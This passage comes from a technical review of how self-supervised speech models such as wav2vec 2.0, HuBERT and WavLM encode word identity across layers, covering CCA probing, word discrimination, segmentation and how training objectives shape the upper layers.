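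With one-hot labels, the best b for any direction a assigns each word the average score of its own segments, and ρ² is then the share of the variance in scores that lies between words. Suppose a direction gives two recordings of "dog" the scores 4 and 6, and two recordings of "sand" the scores 0 and 2. The word averages are 5 and 1, so the variance between words is 4 out of a total of 5, which gives a ρ² of 0.8 and a ρ of about 0.89. If the scores for each word varied more around the same averages, ρ would be lower.

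Pasad's 2025 thesis shows that the first correlation alone is useless with one-hot labels because it is high in every layer. A direction that separates one word from the other 499 is enough to make it high. A plain mean of all the correlations is also flawed, because directions that account for almost none of the variation in the vectors get the same weight as the others.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, therefore introduced projection-weighted CCA, the variant that Pasad and colleagues used. The score is Σ_i α_i ρ_i, with weights

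α_i ∝ Σ_j |⟨h_i, z_j⟩|,

scaled to add up to 1. Here h_i lists the scores of all segments along direction i, and z_j lists the values of the j-th dimension of the original vectors across the same segments. A direction gets a high weight if it accounts for much of the original data. With correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.73, compared with a plain mean of 0.53. Morcos and colleagues tested both on artificial data that mixed a known shared signal with noise. Adding noise dimensions pulled the plain mean down sharply but had little effect on the weighted one.

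Most of the word-identity results come from *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, an earlier comparison of eleven models by Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022). They drew three samples of about 7,000 word segments each, or about 14 recordings for each of the 500 words. They divided each sample into ten parts, fitted the linear maps on eight, chose the stabilising constants on one and measured the correlations on the last. They did this for three different divisions of each sample and averaged the nine scores for each layer.

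They also ran the analysis on networks with random weights. The vectors in these networks changed little from layer to layer, so the rises and falls in the trained networks come from training, not the architecture.

### Why not train a classifier?

Pasad and colleagues avoided classifiers because a classifier's scores depend partly on its size, learning rate and stopping point, and this effect is hard to separate from the network's own contribution. CCA has far fewer settings. It also works with continuous reference vectors, such as descriptions of a word's pronunciation, which have no classes for an ordinary classifier to predict.

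Speed is a weaker argument for using projection-weighted CCA instead of a linear classifier. Pasad timed a single run of each on one layer of wav2vec 2.0 with word labels. On a CPU, CCA took 4.3 seconds and the classifier took 85 seconds. On a GPU, CCA took 1.9 seconds and the classifier took 1.7 seconds, although the classifier also needs repeated runs to find good settings.

CCA is in effect a linear probe with a different training goal and an exact solution. It also learns from word labels, and for vectors of 768 numbers and 500 words, the map it applies to the network's vectors has up to 384,000 entries, as many as the weights of a linear probe for the same task. CCA fits these entries to about 5,600 segments, so it is important to test it on separate segments.

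Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that canonical correlations do not change when an invertible linear map rescales the vectors. A direction that accounts for nearly all the variation can therefore produce the same ρ as one that accounts for a tiny fraction, whereas distances between vectors depend mainly on the directions with the largest variation. Projection weights can restore some sensitivity to scale, but only if they are computed from the network's vectors. According to Pasad, the original implementation computes them from whichever side has fewer dimensions, which for 500 words and 768-dimensional vectors would be the word labels.

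A correlation is also harder to interpret than an accuracy. We cannot tell from a score of 0.8 how many of the 500 words a listener or a program could identify from the vectors, or whether the network represents words as units or only their phonemes. Huo and Dunbar investigated the second question directly.

### Where word properties peak

Pasad and colleagues measured ten networks. Six are the 12-layer ("Base") and 24-layer ("Large") versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, a relative of HuBERT that also learns from noisy and overlapping speech. Two more are the Base and Large versions of AV-HuBERT, which learns from talks in which the speaker's lips are visible. The other two, FaST-VGS+ and VG-HuBERT, are speech-image models that start from the trained Base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT respectively, and then learn to match spoken captions with photographs.

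For each word, the researchers compared the segment vectors with four kinds of reference vector:

| Property | Reference vector for each word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 500 numbers, all 0 except a single 1 | |
| Pronunciation | 128 numbers from a network that places written words near recordings of them | words that sound alike lie close together |
| Grammar | 45 numbers giving how often the word has each part of speech in a tagged corpus | "light": 0.52 noun, 0.41 adjective |
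| Meaning | 41 numbers giving how often the word has each broad sense | "family": 0.96 group, 0.04 act |

The identity test used the 500-word samples. For the other three, Pasad and colleagues took about 364,000 recordings of 9,900 different words.

Information about word identity peaks in the intermediate layers of wav2vec 2.0 and drops markedly towards the top, while in HuBERT, WavLM and AV-HuBERT it is concentrated in higher layers. The other three properties show the same split between networks. They peak in layers 5 to 7 of FaST-VGS+ and the Base version of wav2vec 2.0, in layers 8 to 11 of the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0, and in much higher layers of the other networks. Pasad and colleagues link the difference to the training targets, but *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) attributes it to HuBERT's repeated rounds of training.

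In every network, pronunciation peaks in lower layers than grammar and meaning. The speech-image models showed a similar order, with speech sounds easiest to identify in low layers and words in higher ones. Grammar and meaning peak in the same layers of the Base networks, whereas text networks such as BERT represent different kinds of grammatical information best at different depths. Pasad and colleagues suggest that a speech network uses most of its layers to process the sounds, while a text network takes pieces of words as input and can use all its layers for everything else.

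The Large networks have a sharper peak for meaning, at layer 11 of wav2vec 2.0 and layer 19 of HuBERT and WavLM. Pasad observes that word identity dips slightly at these same layers. She suggests that fine-grained meaning may be confined to a few layers, while the layers around them hold simpler properties equally well.

The exact layer of a peak also depends on the reference vectors. In 2021, Pasad and colleagues compared the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 with GloVe vectors, which describe a word by the words that occur near it in text, and found the strongest match in layers 14 to 16. With the 41 sense categories, the same network peaks at layer 11. Both results place meaning near the middle of the network, but neither identifies a layer that encodes meaning regardless of the reference vectors used.

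All four kinds of reference vector are also fixed for each word. "Light" gets the same grammar vector whether it is a noun meaning a lamp or an adjective describing a suitcase. A layer that identifies words well can therefore match the grammar and meaning vectors without representing how the speaker used the word in that sentence.

### The middle of a word

Pasad and colleagues next asked which frames of a word carry its identity. They took single frames at five evenly spaced points, starting with the first frame, and also averaged the frames in each quarter of the word separately. If "dog" lasts 0.4 seconds, it covers 20 frames, so each quarter has five.

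Frames near the centre were the most informative. A single central frame correlated with word identity as strongly as the average of all the frames, and so did the second and third quarters. This held in all the networks tested.

By the intermediate layers, the vector for the central frame of "dog" contains information from the whole word and its surroundings, so the result does not show that 20 milliseconds of sound from the middle of a word can identify it. Frames at the edges probably do worse because neighbouring sounds overlap there and because small errors in the aligner's times assign some frames to the wrong word. For the same reason, the researchers used only the middle third of each phoneme in their phoneme measurements.

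A plain average over the word's frames loses little by this measure. The edge frames dilute the central ones, but a linear map can correct for this and still recover the word. The average does worse without one.

### Telling whether two recordings contain the same word

In acoustic word discrimination, a program decides whether two speech segments contain the same word, so it doesn't need a list of word labels to predict. Pasad and colleagues ranked pairs of segments by similarity and reported average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve traced by varying the similarity threshold.

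Same-word pairs are very rare in this test. In a 2021 version, Pasad and colleagues used 2,400 segments covering 300 different words, which form about 2.9 million pairs. If each word had eight segments, only about 8,400 pairs, or 0.3%, would match, and a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.003. Even a modest score therefore means the vectors group recordings of the same word far better than chance.

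The researchers compared segments in three increasingly complex ways. For the pooled comparison, they averaged the frames of each segment and computed the cosine distance between the two averages, without any training. Networks whose vectors had correlated about equally well with word identity performed very differently on this test. For example, WavLM did best and wav2vec 2.0 did worst among the Base networks that Pasad discusses.

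The time-aligned comparison keeps the frames separate. Dynamic time warping stretches one recording against the other so that similar frames line up, which allows for differences in speaking rate. It fills in a grid with one row for each frame of the first segment and one column for each frame of the second, using

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) ],

where d(i, j) is the cosine distance between frame i and frame j. The value in the last corner is the total cost of the best alignment. Every network did better with this method than with pooling, and the gap between networks narrowed. wav2vec 2.0 gained the most and WavLM the least.

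Finally, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on the frames, using the phoneme sequences of about 10,000 words from Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations. For each model, they used the layer that had done best in the pooled comparison on Switchboard. Average precision reached 0.93 with layer 8 of wav2vec 2.0, 0.94 with layer 9 of HuBERT and 0.95 with layer 10 of WavLM, all in the Base versions. The large differences between the models had nearly vanished, but their order stayed the same.

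The trained comparison network accounts for much of these last scores. An earlier, similar system reached 0.84 using ordinary spectrogram features instead of a self-supervised network. The improvement over 0.84 is therefore a better measure of the speech encoder's contribution than the near-perfect totals, though some of that improvement may come from differences in training between the two systems.

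### Encoded, but not easy to read out

Two networks can have the same correlation with word identity and very different pooled discrimination scores because CCA adjusts the vectors before comparing them and cosine distance does not. A made-up example with two dimensions shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the first dimension depends on the speaker and has a value of 10 or −10, while the second depends on the word and has a value of 1 for "dog" and −1 for "sand":

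| Recording | Vector | Cosine similarity to speaker A's "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "dog", speaker A | (10, 1) | 1.00 |
| "dog", speaker B | (−10, 1) | −0.98 |
| "sand", speaker A | (10, −1) | 0.98 |

CCA picks out the second dimension and gives a perfect correlation with the word. Cosine similarity depends almost entirely on the first dimension, so two different words from one speaker score as nearly identical, and the same word from two speakers scores as opposite. Comparing the vectors directly therefore gives the wrong answer, even though they encode the word completely. CCA doesn't reveal this problem because it ignores the relative scale of the dimensions, a limitation that Kornblith and colleagues described.

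Pasad and colleagues propose a somewhat different explanation for the real networks, which is that wav2vec 2.0 spreads word information across a segment's frames in a way that averaging and cosine distance do not easily extract. Two of their results support this. Time alignment helped wav2vec 2.0 more than any other network, and in the pooled comparison, the second quarter of each word gave better results than the whole word for both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. For WavLM, averaging all the frames worked best.

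But averaging cannot have destroyed the information, because CCA recovered it from the same averages. The most likely explanation combines the two. The averaged wav2vec 2.0 vector still encodes the word, but in directions that contribute little to the vector's length, so other properties dominate the distances between vectors. Nobody has shown that the speaker is the main such property. Researchers could test this explanation by rescaling the averaged vectors so that all directions vary equally, then repeating the pooled comparison. The rescaling requires no word labels. If scale is the problem, wav2vec 2.0 should nearly catch up.

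The distinction between encoded information and information that is easy to read out matters for claims about what a network has learned. A high correlation shows that some linear map, fitted with word labels, can separate the words. Good pooled discrimination shows more, because recordings of the same word already lie close together in the vectors the network produces, without any fitting to labels.

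The ranking of networks also depends on the recordings. The 24-layer WavLM did worse than the 12-layer version on LibriSpeech audiobooks but better on Switchboard telephone calls. Pasad and colleagues suggest that this may be because its training data include spontaneous speech. The best layers, however, were much the same for both corpora. These experiments therefore show more reliably where a network holds word information than which network holds the most.

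### Finding word boundaries

Every test so far relied on an aligner to mark the words. Pasad and colleagues also tried their boundary-finding method, which looks for sharp changes between neighbouring frames, on the Buckeye corpus of recorded interviews. The table compares their best layer for each network with two earlier methods. The last column, recall divided by precision, gives the number of boundaries a method places for each real one.

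| Method | Layer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Placed per real boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG-HuBERT | 10 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 41.0 | 1.32 |
| HuBERT Base | 9 | 33.8 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 1.38 |
| WavLM Base | 8 | 31.9 | 45.7 | 37.6 | 1.43 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 7 | 27.0 | 47.2 | 34.3 | 1.75 |
| Earlier: dynamic programming with a trained network | | 35.3 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 1.07 |
| Earlier: attention weights of VG-HuBERT | | 36.2 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 0.89 |

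For every 100 real word boundaries, the best method places 132, of which about 48 are correct, a precision of about 36%. If a speaker produces four words a second, randomly placed boundaries would have a precision of roughly 16%, because the stretches within 20 milliseconds of a real boundary cover about 16% of the recording. The method is therefore better than chance but still far from dividing speech into words. Many of the extra boundaries may mark changes between sounds inside a word.

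The lead over earlier methods also depends on the measure. The R-value penalises surplus boundaries more heavily than F1 does, and the two earlier methods score higher on it, with 44.3 and 45.6 against 39.5 for VG-HuBERT and 8.9 for wav2vec 2.0. The algorithm requires no training, but the researchers used known word boundaries to tune it. For each layer, they chose the distance measure, smoothing window and threshold that gave the best F1 on about 2,000 LibriSpeech utterances.

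Self-supervised vectors appear useful for building a vocabulary from unlabelled speech. *Should Top-Down Clustering Affect Boundaries in Unsupervised Word Discovery?* (2025) describes a system that cuts speech into word-like segments and groups similar ones into a lexicon. HuBERT vectors gave better boundaries than MFCCs. With the same boundaries, averaged HuBERT vectors also produced much purer groups than a selection of MFCC frames. They improved the normalised edit distance, which measures how far the phoneme sequences within a group differ, by 37.6 percentage points. The grouping used no word labels, which makes this a stricter test than a probe. But the two setups differed in both their features and how they combined frames, so the gain can't be attributed to HuBERT's vectors alone.

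VG-HuBERT leads in segmentation, and both networks that were trained further on photographs beat the speech-only networks they started from at word discrimination, segmentation and sentence similarity. Pasad and colleagues suggest that the visual context helps. However, the further training also added 742 hours of spoken captions, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the pictures from that of the extra speech.

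The sentence-similarity test again uses whole utterances. Pasad and colleagues took 638 pairs of spoken sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning, and compared the ratings with the cosine similarity of the pooled vectors. The best result, a rank correlation of 0.64, came from layer 11 of VG-HuBERT, using a summary vector that the network learns for each utterance. Counting the words that two transcripts share gave 0.4. The relatedness test on speech-image models had left open whether a vector that only listed a caption's words would do as well. On these sentences, at least, counting exact shared words does much worse.

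### Whisper, and other ways of measuring

In her thesis, Pasad extended the analysis to Whisper, which learns from transcribed speech. Word identity rises steadily through its encoder and is highest in the top layer, while phoneme information peaks earlier and then declines slightly. One would expect this of a network that has to output pieces of written words. More surprisingly, Whisper did no better than the speech-only networks at sentence similarity. Pasad suggests that the meaning may be in the decoder, which produces the text, or may be lost when the encoder's frames are averaged.

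She also checked whether the results depend on CCA. On the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec, she compared several variants of CCA with four other tools, including a linear classifier and mutual information. To compute mutual information, she grouped the vectors into clusters and measured how much a segment's cluster reveals about its word. All the tools except the first canonical correlation on its own gave broadly similar curves for word identity in the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0. In 2021, Pasad and colleagues had already found that mutual information and word discrimination rose and fell together across the layers of every version of wav2vec 2.0.

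To choose between the tools, Pasad tested how well each one predicts which layers are useful. She trained small networks on single frozen layers for four tasks: recognising phonemes, transcribing speech, identifying a speaker's intent and classifying the situation in which a command would occur. When she pooled layers from different networks, projection-weighted CCA tracked task performance most reliably. In the 2022 comparison, Pasad and colleagues had found an average rank correlation of 0.90 between a layer's word-identity score and its task performance across ten combinations of task and network. The score can therefore help researchers choose layers for training a new classifier, but it isn't evidence that the network itself relies on the words.

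The tools' results differ most clearly for data2vec, which learns to predict averaged vectors from the upper layers of a copy of itself. A linear classifier identified words almost perfectly from most of the model's layers, while scores from the other tools varied with depth. Pasad does not explain this difference. A classifier only has to give the right word the highest score, but CCA scores also depend on how tightly the recordings of each word cluster, so a classifier's accuracy can be near its maximum in layers whose CCA scores still differ.

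## How the training objective moves words across layers

The 12-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have almost the same architecture and were trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks. But word identity peaks near the middle of wav2vec 2.0 and closer to the top of HuBERT, so depth alone can't determine where word identity peaks. Comparisons like this are close to experiments, because if two networks differ in only one part of their training, a difference between their layers probably comes from that part. Most published networks differ in several ways, so the most informative comparisons come from researchers who trained their own networks and changed one thing at a time.

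### Back towards the input

Pasad and colleagues compared eleven models by measuring how much each transformer layer differed from the sound input. They computed the canonical correlation between a layer's frames and the output of the convolutional layers below it, a measure that requires no labels. In wav2vec 2.0, the correlation is high in the lowest layers, drops in the middle and rises again towards the top. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, shows a similar pattern. The correlation also rises again in the top layers of FaST-VGS+ and XLSR-53, a wav2vec 2.0 model for 53 languages. It rises much less in HuBERT, WavLM and AV-HuBERT.

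This division matches the training targets, which come from the convolutional layers in the first three networks and from a middle transformer layer in the other three. Suppose the hidden frame is part of the word "dog". A middle layer of wav2vec 2.0 can use the surrounding speech to infer that the word is probably "dog", but the top layer has to produce a vector that matches 20 milliseconds of sound, so the word's identity is useful there only for what it implies about that sound.

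The networks that return towards the input also lose the most word information in their top layers, which makes those layers less useful in practice. When Pasad and colleagues trained small networks on single frozen layers, the best layer was always below the top two. Training for speech recognition failed to converge with layers 22 and 24 of the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0, even though these layers still had a correlation of 0.6 with phoneme labels.

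Comparing the eleven models can't establish which part of training matters, because HuBERT differs from wav2vec 2.0 in its loss, its targets and its number of training rounds. Hsu and colleagues found that phonetic information peaked at a lower layer in the first-round HuBERT, which predicts MFCC clusters, than in later rounds. The loss was the same in every round, so Pasad and colleagues suggested that the source of the targets might matter more than the form of the loss.

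### Fine-tuning rewrites the top

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison because it changes the objective but keeps the same architecture and starting weights. In 2021, Pasad and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 before and after fine-tuning for transcription on 10 minutes, 100 hours or 960 hours of labelled speech. Fine-tuning left the convolutional layers unchanged.

After fine-tuning, the top layers continue to move away from the input, whereas before they returned towards it. The higher layers change the most. In the 24-layer network, layers 19 to 24 all gained information about word identity. Phoneme information did not always increase, and measures of word meaning improved much less than those of word identity. This fits the new task, since a network can spell a word correctly without representing what it means.

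If the top layers have specialised in predicting sound, they should be a poor starting point for transcription. Pasad and colleagues tested this by resetting between one and three of the top layers of the 12-layer network to random weights before fine-tuning. The table shows word error rates, the number of transcription errors per 100 spoken words, for the best setting with each amount of labelled speech:

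| Labelled speech | Layers reset | Clean recordings: standard → reset | Harder recordings: standard → reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 49.0 → 44.1 | 56.7 → 51.8 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 20.3 → 19.8 | 29.8 → 29.3 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 20.6 → 19.4 |

When the model was fine-tuned on only ten minutes of labelled speech, random weights in the top three layers worked better than the weights from 960 hours of pretraining. This result supports the layer-by-layer measurements without relying on a probe. The advantage is smaller with more labelled speech, probably because longer fine-tuning can retrain unhelpful layers.

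*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned for transcription and one fine-tuned to identify speakers. For the first two, the researchers used single frames to predict the spoken word's fastText vector, which represents how the word is used in written text. The predictions were best around layer 7 in both versions, but they worsened less over layers 9 to 12 in the version fine-tuned for transcription, so this fine-tuning preserved more word information near the top.

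This effect depends on the task. Phonemes became harder to decode in the final layers of the speaker-identification network, as they did without fine-tuning, but remained easy to decode in those of the transcription network. Speaker identity became harder to decode towards the top of the transcription network and easier towards the top of the speaker-identification network.

Shen and colleagues also reversed the direction of the probe. Their "encoding probe" predicts the network's vectors from known properties of the speech: its acoustics, phonemes, speaker, grammar and words. They measured the share of the variation in the vectors that these properties leave unexplained,

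UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²,

where SS_res is the sum of squared prediction errors and SS_tot is the total variation. They then removed one property and fitted the probe again. For example, if removing the word vectors raised UV from 0.50 to 0.56, words would account for 6% of the variation that the other properties could not explain.

Words contributed more to the vectors after fine-tuning for transcription than before. In the upper layers of the speaker network, removing speaker identity raised UV almost to 1, while removing phonemes or acoustics made hardly any difference. A conventional probe could still decode phonemes from these layers better than baseline. A probe can therefore detect information that accounts for almost none of the variation in a layer's vectors. A modest word score in the last layers of any encoder may likewise reflect information that accounts for very little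 of the variation.

### Pictures as the final objective

VG-HuBERT's developers started from HuBERT and reset its top three layers before training it on photographs. When Pasad and colleagues used each layer to find word boundaries, VG-HuBERT's scores fell only slightly in the last few layers, unlike those of the other networks. VG-HuBERT and AV-HuBERT also lost the least information about pronunciation, grammar and meaning in their top layers.

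Pasad and colleagues attribute VG-HuBERT's small drop in the boundary test to how close its last layers are to the image-matching loss. FaST-VGS+ also learns from photographs, but only the masked-prediction loss trains the last few of the layers they analysed, and its scores fall there. Training with pictures thus seems to preserve word information in the top layers only if the image-matching loss acts on those layers.

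VG-HuBERT starts from HuBERT and FaST-VGS+ starts from wav2vec 2.0, so some of the difference between them may come from the starting networks. A better test would put an image-matching loss directly on top of wav2vec 2.0 and remove the masked-prediction loss.

The original FaST-VGS comes close to this design. It starts from 8 of wav2vec 2.0's 12 transformer layers and trains only on image matching, but its later layers still become more like the input again. Pasad and colleagues could not explain why. The pattern may be left over from wav2vec 2.0's original training, though no one has tested this. In Merkx and colleagues' encoders, AUC drops after the second layer, which shows that training on image matching can also discard word information.

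### The loss or its targets

Huo and Dunbar separated the form of the loss from its targets in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. They built a HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss, which compares the right answer with a sample of wrong ones instead of with every cluster label. They trained both this version and an ordinary HuBERT for two rounds, with 250,000 updates per round.

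Both versions followed HuBERT's usual schedule of 100 MFCC clusters in the first round and, after a restart from random weights, 500 clusters from layer 6 of the ordinary first-round HuBERT. The two losses gave much the same results for word identity, but the two rounds did not:

| Training round | Layers with the highest word correlation | Peak correlation | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with either loss | 6 and 7 | about 0.60 | falls almost to its initial level |
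| Second, with either loss | 9 | about 0.66 | falls much less |

The first-round networks behave like wav2vec 2.0, even when they use HuBERT's loss. Huo and Dunbar also trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, because the second round might benefit from more total training, since its targets come from a network that has already had 250,000 updates. This model still behaved like the first-round networks.

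However, the two rounds differed in both the source of the targets and the number of clusters, which rose from 100 to 500. A third round by Huo and Dunbar helps to separate these effects, because it kept 500 clusters but took them from layer 9 of the second-round HuBERT. The word correlation rose again, both at its peak and in the last layers, so a better source can help even when the number of clusters stays the same.

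Speaker information changed in the opposite direction. It was highest in the final layers of the first-round networks but dropped there in the second round and again in the third. Huo and Dunbar suggest that the middle layers learn abstract properties such as words, and that the last layers convert these into whatever the targets require. To predict MFCC clusters, the last layers have to return to the details of the sound. Clusters from a middle layer already reflect some of the abstraction, so the last layers can retain more of it.

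They also suggest that wav2vec 2.0 may be at a disadvantage because its target codes keep changing during training. This may contribute to the loss of word information in the late layers, but it can't be necessary, because first-round HuBERT has fixed targets and loses word information there too.

Tanibata and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from HuBERT's two training stages, but they measured phonemes, not words. After 250,000 updates in each stage, phonemes were easiest to identify from layer 5 in the first stage and layer 9 in the second. The loss was also the same in both stages, so the change of targets is the likely cause.

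The exact peak is less reliable than it appears. Tanibata and colleagues trained each model only once, and at the end of the first stage the best layer led by less than 0.002. Averages over groups of layers give stronger evidence of a shift. They are F1 scores, averaged equally over the phoneme classes:

| Layers | First stage, 250,000 updates | Second stage, 400,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
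| 5–8 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 10–12 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The lowest layers did not gain, which suggests that the second stage didn't simply improve the whole network. But these averages compare stages of unequal length, so they isolate the effect of the targets less cleanly than the comparison at 250,000 updates.

Phoneme results are also an imperfect guide to words. In Huo and Dunbar's third round, the word correlation rose while the phoneme correlation barely changed. The late drop extends beyond words and phonemes to stress. In Tanibata and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0, probes for which syllable of a word is stressed scored 0.88 at layer 8 but only 0.64 in the top two layers.

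### When words appear during training

In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) followed how words are encoded across layers and over training. They trained two copies each of wav2vec 2.0, first-round HuBERT and second-round HuBERT, starting each copy from different random weights. All six networks had 12 layers and were trained on 831 hours of Dutch, including conversations, interviews, news broadcasts and audiobooks. They tested a checkpoint every 1,000 updates up to 100,000.

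They measured nine levels of structure: acoustics, phonemes, syllable forms, syllable types (patterns of consonants and vowels), word forms, word meaning, homophones, parts of speech and sentence structure. For word forms, they took ten recordings of each of 250 words, all by the same audiobook reader, and averaged the frames within each word. Linear discriminant analysis then found the directions in the vector space that best separate the words, and the researchers computed a silhouette score on held-out recordings. For one recording, the score is

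s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from other recordings of the same word and b is its average distance from recordings of the nearest different word. With a = 2 and b = 5, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means that the recordings do not form separate groups. Since there was only one reader, high scores don't show that the same word from different speakers would end up in the same group.

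The baseline was a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of environmental sounds. This is a more demanding comparison than a network with random weights, because the baseline has already learned to process sounds other than speech.

After 100,000 updates, wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT have similar layer patterns. Acoustics, phonemes and syllables peak one after another in the earlier layers, while word and grammar information is mostly concentrated in layer 7. In second-round HuBERT, phonemes, syllables and word forms peak in later layers and remain strong in the final layers. Meaning and grammar peak before them and decline in the final layers.

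Second-round HuBERT also had higher peak scores than first-round HuBERT on every measure except acoustics. The gain in grammar is surprising because the second round's training targets came from layer 6 of first-round HuBERT, where the scores for parts of speech and sentence structure were no better than the baseline's. The second network must have learned more about grammar than probes could easily detect in its targets.

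In the wav2vec 2.0 network whose learning curves the researchers describe in detail, the acoustic scores rose first and levelled off after about 10,000 training updates. Word forms and most of the other measures overtook the environmental-sound baseline at around the same point, followed by parts of speech at around 25,000 updates and sentence structure at around 50,000. The layer pattern formed between 10,000 and 50,000 updates and then changed little.

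De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared the order in which properties develop by fitting an S-shaped curve to each score and marking where the curve reached 95% of its maximum. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, phonemes, syllables and words developed together, after acoustics but before grammar. In some networks, meaning or the distinction between homophones reached the 95% point before word forms did. In second-round HuBERT, the curves were closer together, and phonemes and syllables developed first.

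In these networks, words therefore emerge largely alongside phonemes, not after phoneme learning has finished. Earlier studies by Khorrami and colleagues (2023) and Orhan and colleagues (2026) found that phoneme distinctions came before word distinctions, with some overlap. The results are compatible, especially since the 95% mark shows when a property stops improving, not when it first becomes detectable. Training wav2vec 2.0 and second-round HuBERT for another 100,000 updates consistently improved only the encoding of sentence structure.

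### Encoders trained to produce text

*Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 speech encoders on 71 tasks, 67 on grammar and 4 on meaning. Each task uses pairs of synthesised sentences that differ in one word or word ending, such as "The hospital appreciates Claire" and "The hospitals appreciates Claire". A linear classifier receives the average of all frames from one layer and predicts whether the sentence is acceptable.

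Scores for the self-supervised models peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply in the last few. In encoders from transcription systems and audio-language models, which combine speech input with a text-generating language model, scores stayed level or kept rising. But at their best layers, the self-supervised models did better than the transcription encoders, with over 90% accuracy on syntax. Training on text seems to affect how much grammatical information remains in the top layers more than how much the network can learn. The models also differ in size and training data, so comparing how scores change across layers is more reliable than comparing peak scores.

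These tasks do not measure word identity, and the Dutch results show that a late drop in grammar scores does not necessarily mean the network has lost the words. HuBERT was among the models whose grammar scores fell in the last layers, but second-round HuBERT kept its word-form information there.

Researchers have published few layer-by-layer results on words for the encoders inside current speech-language models. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) comes close by measuring how well text can be decoded from Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. In Qwen2-Audio, text can already be decoded from what the encoder passes to the language model. The score is about 0.50 at the language model's input and declines only in later layers. In Ultravox, transcription happens across the whole model. The role of a given language-model layer can therefore differ between systems, depending on how much of the transcription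 the encoder has already done.

Gemma-4-12B has no separate speech encoder. A linear projection turns each 40 milliseconds of sound into a vector, which the language model's 48 layers then process. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) found that layer 11 was best both for identifying phonemes and for detecting where words begin. Word beginnings reached an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.47 for always choosing the more common answer. The probe could also distinguish word beginnings from phoneme changes inside words, with a score of 0.85 against 0.43. The study did not test whether a probe could identify which word was being spoken.

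Phoneme scores in Gemma fell from 0.65 at layer 11 to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48. So training a model to produce text does not guarantee that speech information can still be decoded from its top layers. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 has to produce letters directly from the frames of its last layer, whereas text positions in a language model can draw on the audio frames in earlier layers. The audio frames in the language model's last layer may therefore no longer need to carry the phonemes.

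### Why the last layers lose words

The comparisons suggest that the last layers convert information into the form that the training targets or outputs require. Word information drops in these layers when the targets are close to the sound, as in wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT. More of it survives when the network is trained to predict clusters derived from a middle layer or to output letters. Neither the contrastive loss nor the amount of training explains the difference.

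Part of the drop could still come from information moving out of a word's own frames, since most of the word measurements average only those frames. When He and colleagues averaged the whole sentence, which should retain information that has merely moved to neighbouring frames, they still found a late drop. Movement is therefore unlikely to explain all of the loss in grammar, but it might still explain the loss in word identity. Researchers could test this by running a word-presence probe on whole-utterance averages from the last layers of wav2vec 2.0. If word information has only moved, the probe should do about as well there as in the middle layers.

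The usual tests also underestimate how much word and phoneme information the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 encode during training. Self-supervised training scores the network only on hidden frames, but researchers usually hide nothing when they extract vectors for a probe. When Pasad and colleagues hid parts of the input and analysed only those parts, word and phoneme information increased in the last two layers and decreased in all the others. This mismatch between training and testing cannot explain why wav2vec 2.0 differs from HuBERT, because HuBERT learns from hidden frames too.

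The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 also lose variety in a more general sense. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *INSIDESSL*, measured how evenly the frames of an utterance use the available dimensions, without any word labels. Their measure is the entropy

E = −Σ_r λ_r log λ_r,

where λ_r is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction r. It is zero if all the vectors lie along one direction and highest if they use every direction equally. On a scale where the maximum is 1, most of the models fell gently from about 0.82 to 0.75 across their layers. The 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 collapsed at layer 11, almost to the level of a spectrogram.

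Such a collapse could make many properties harder to decode, not just words. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda suspect it comes from the learned codes wav2vec 2.0 uses as targets, but they do not rule out the optimisation process or the projection after the last layer. First-round HuBERT could help narrow down the cause, because it loses word information in its top layers without using learned codes. If its entropy stays high, the collapse is a separate problem from the loss of words.

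## Checking what the classifier itself contributes

The word-presence probe of Merkx and colleagues has about 0.94 million weights (460 × 2,048), learned from captions labelled with the right words, so part of its score could come from the probe rather than the encoder. Training a probe on random labels tests how much it can learn by itself. The encoder's architecture may also contribute, because even a network with random weights transforms the sound, and probing such a network tests this. The captions may contribute too, because some words predict others, and comparing captions of the same scene would test this.

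### Random labels as a control

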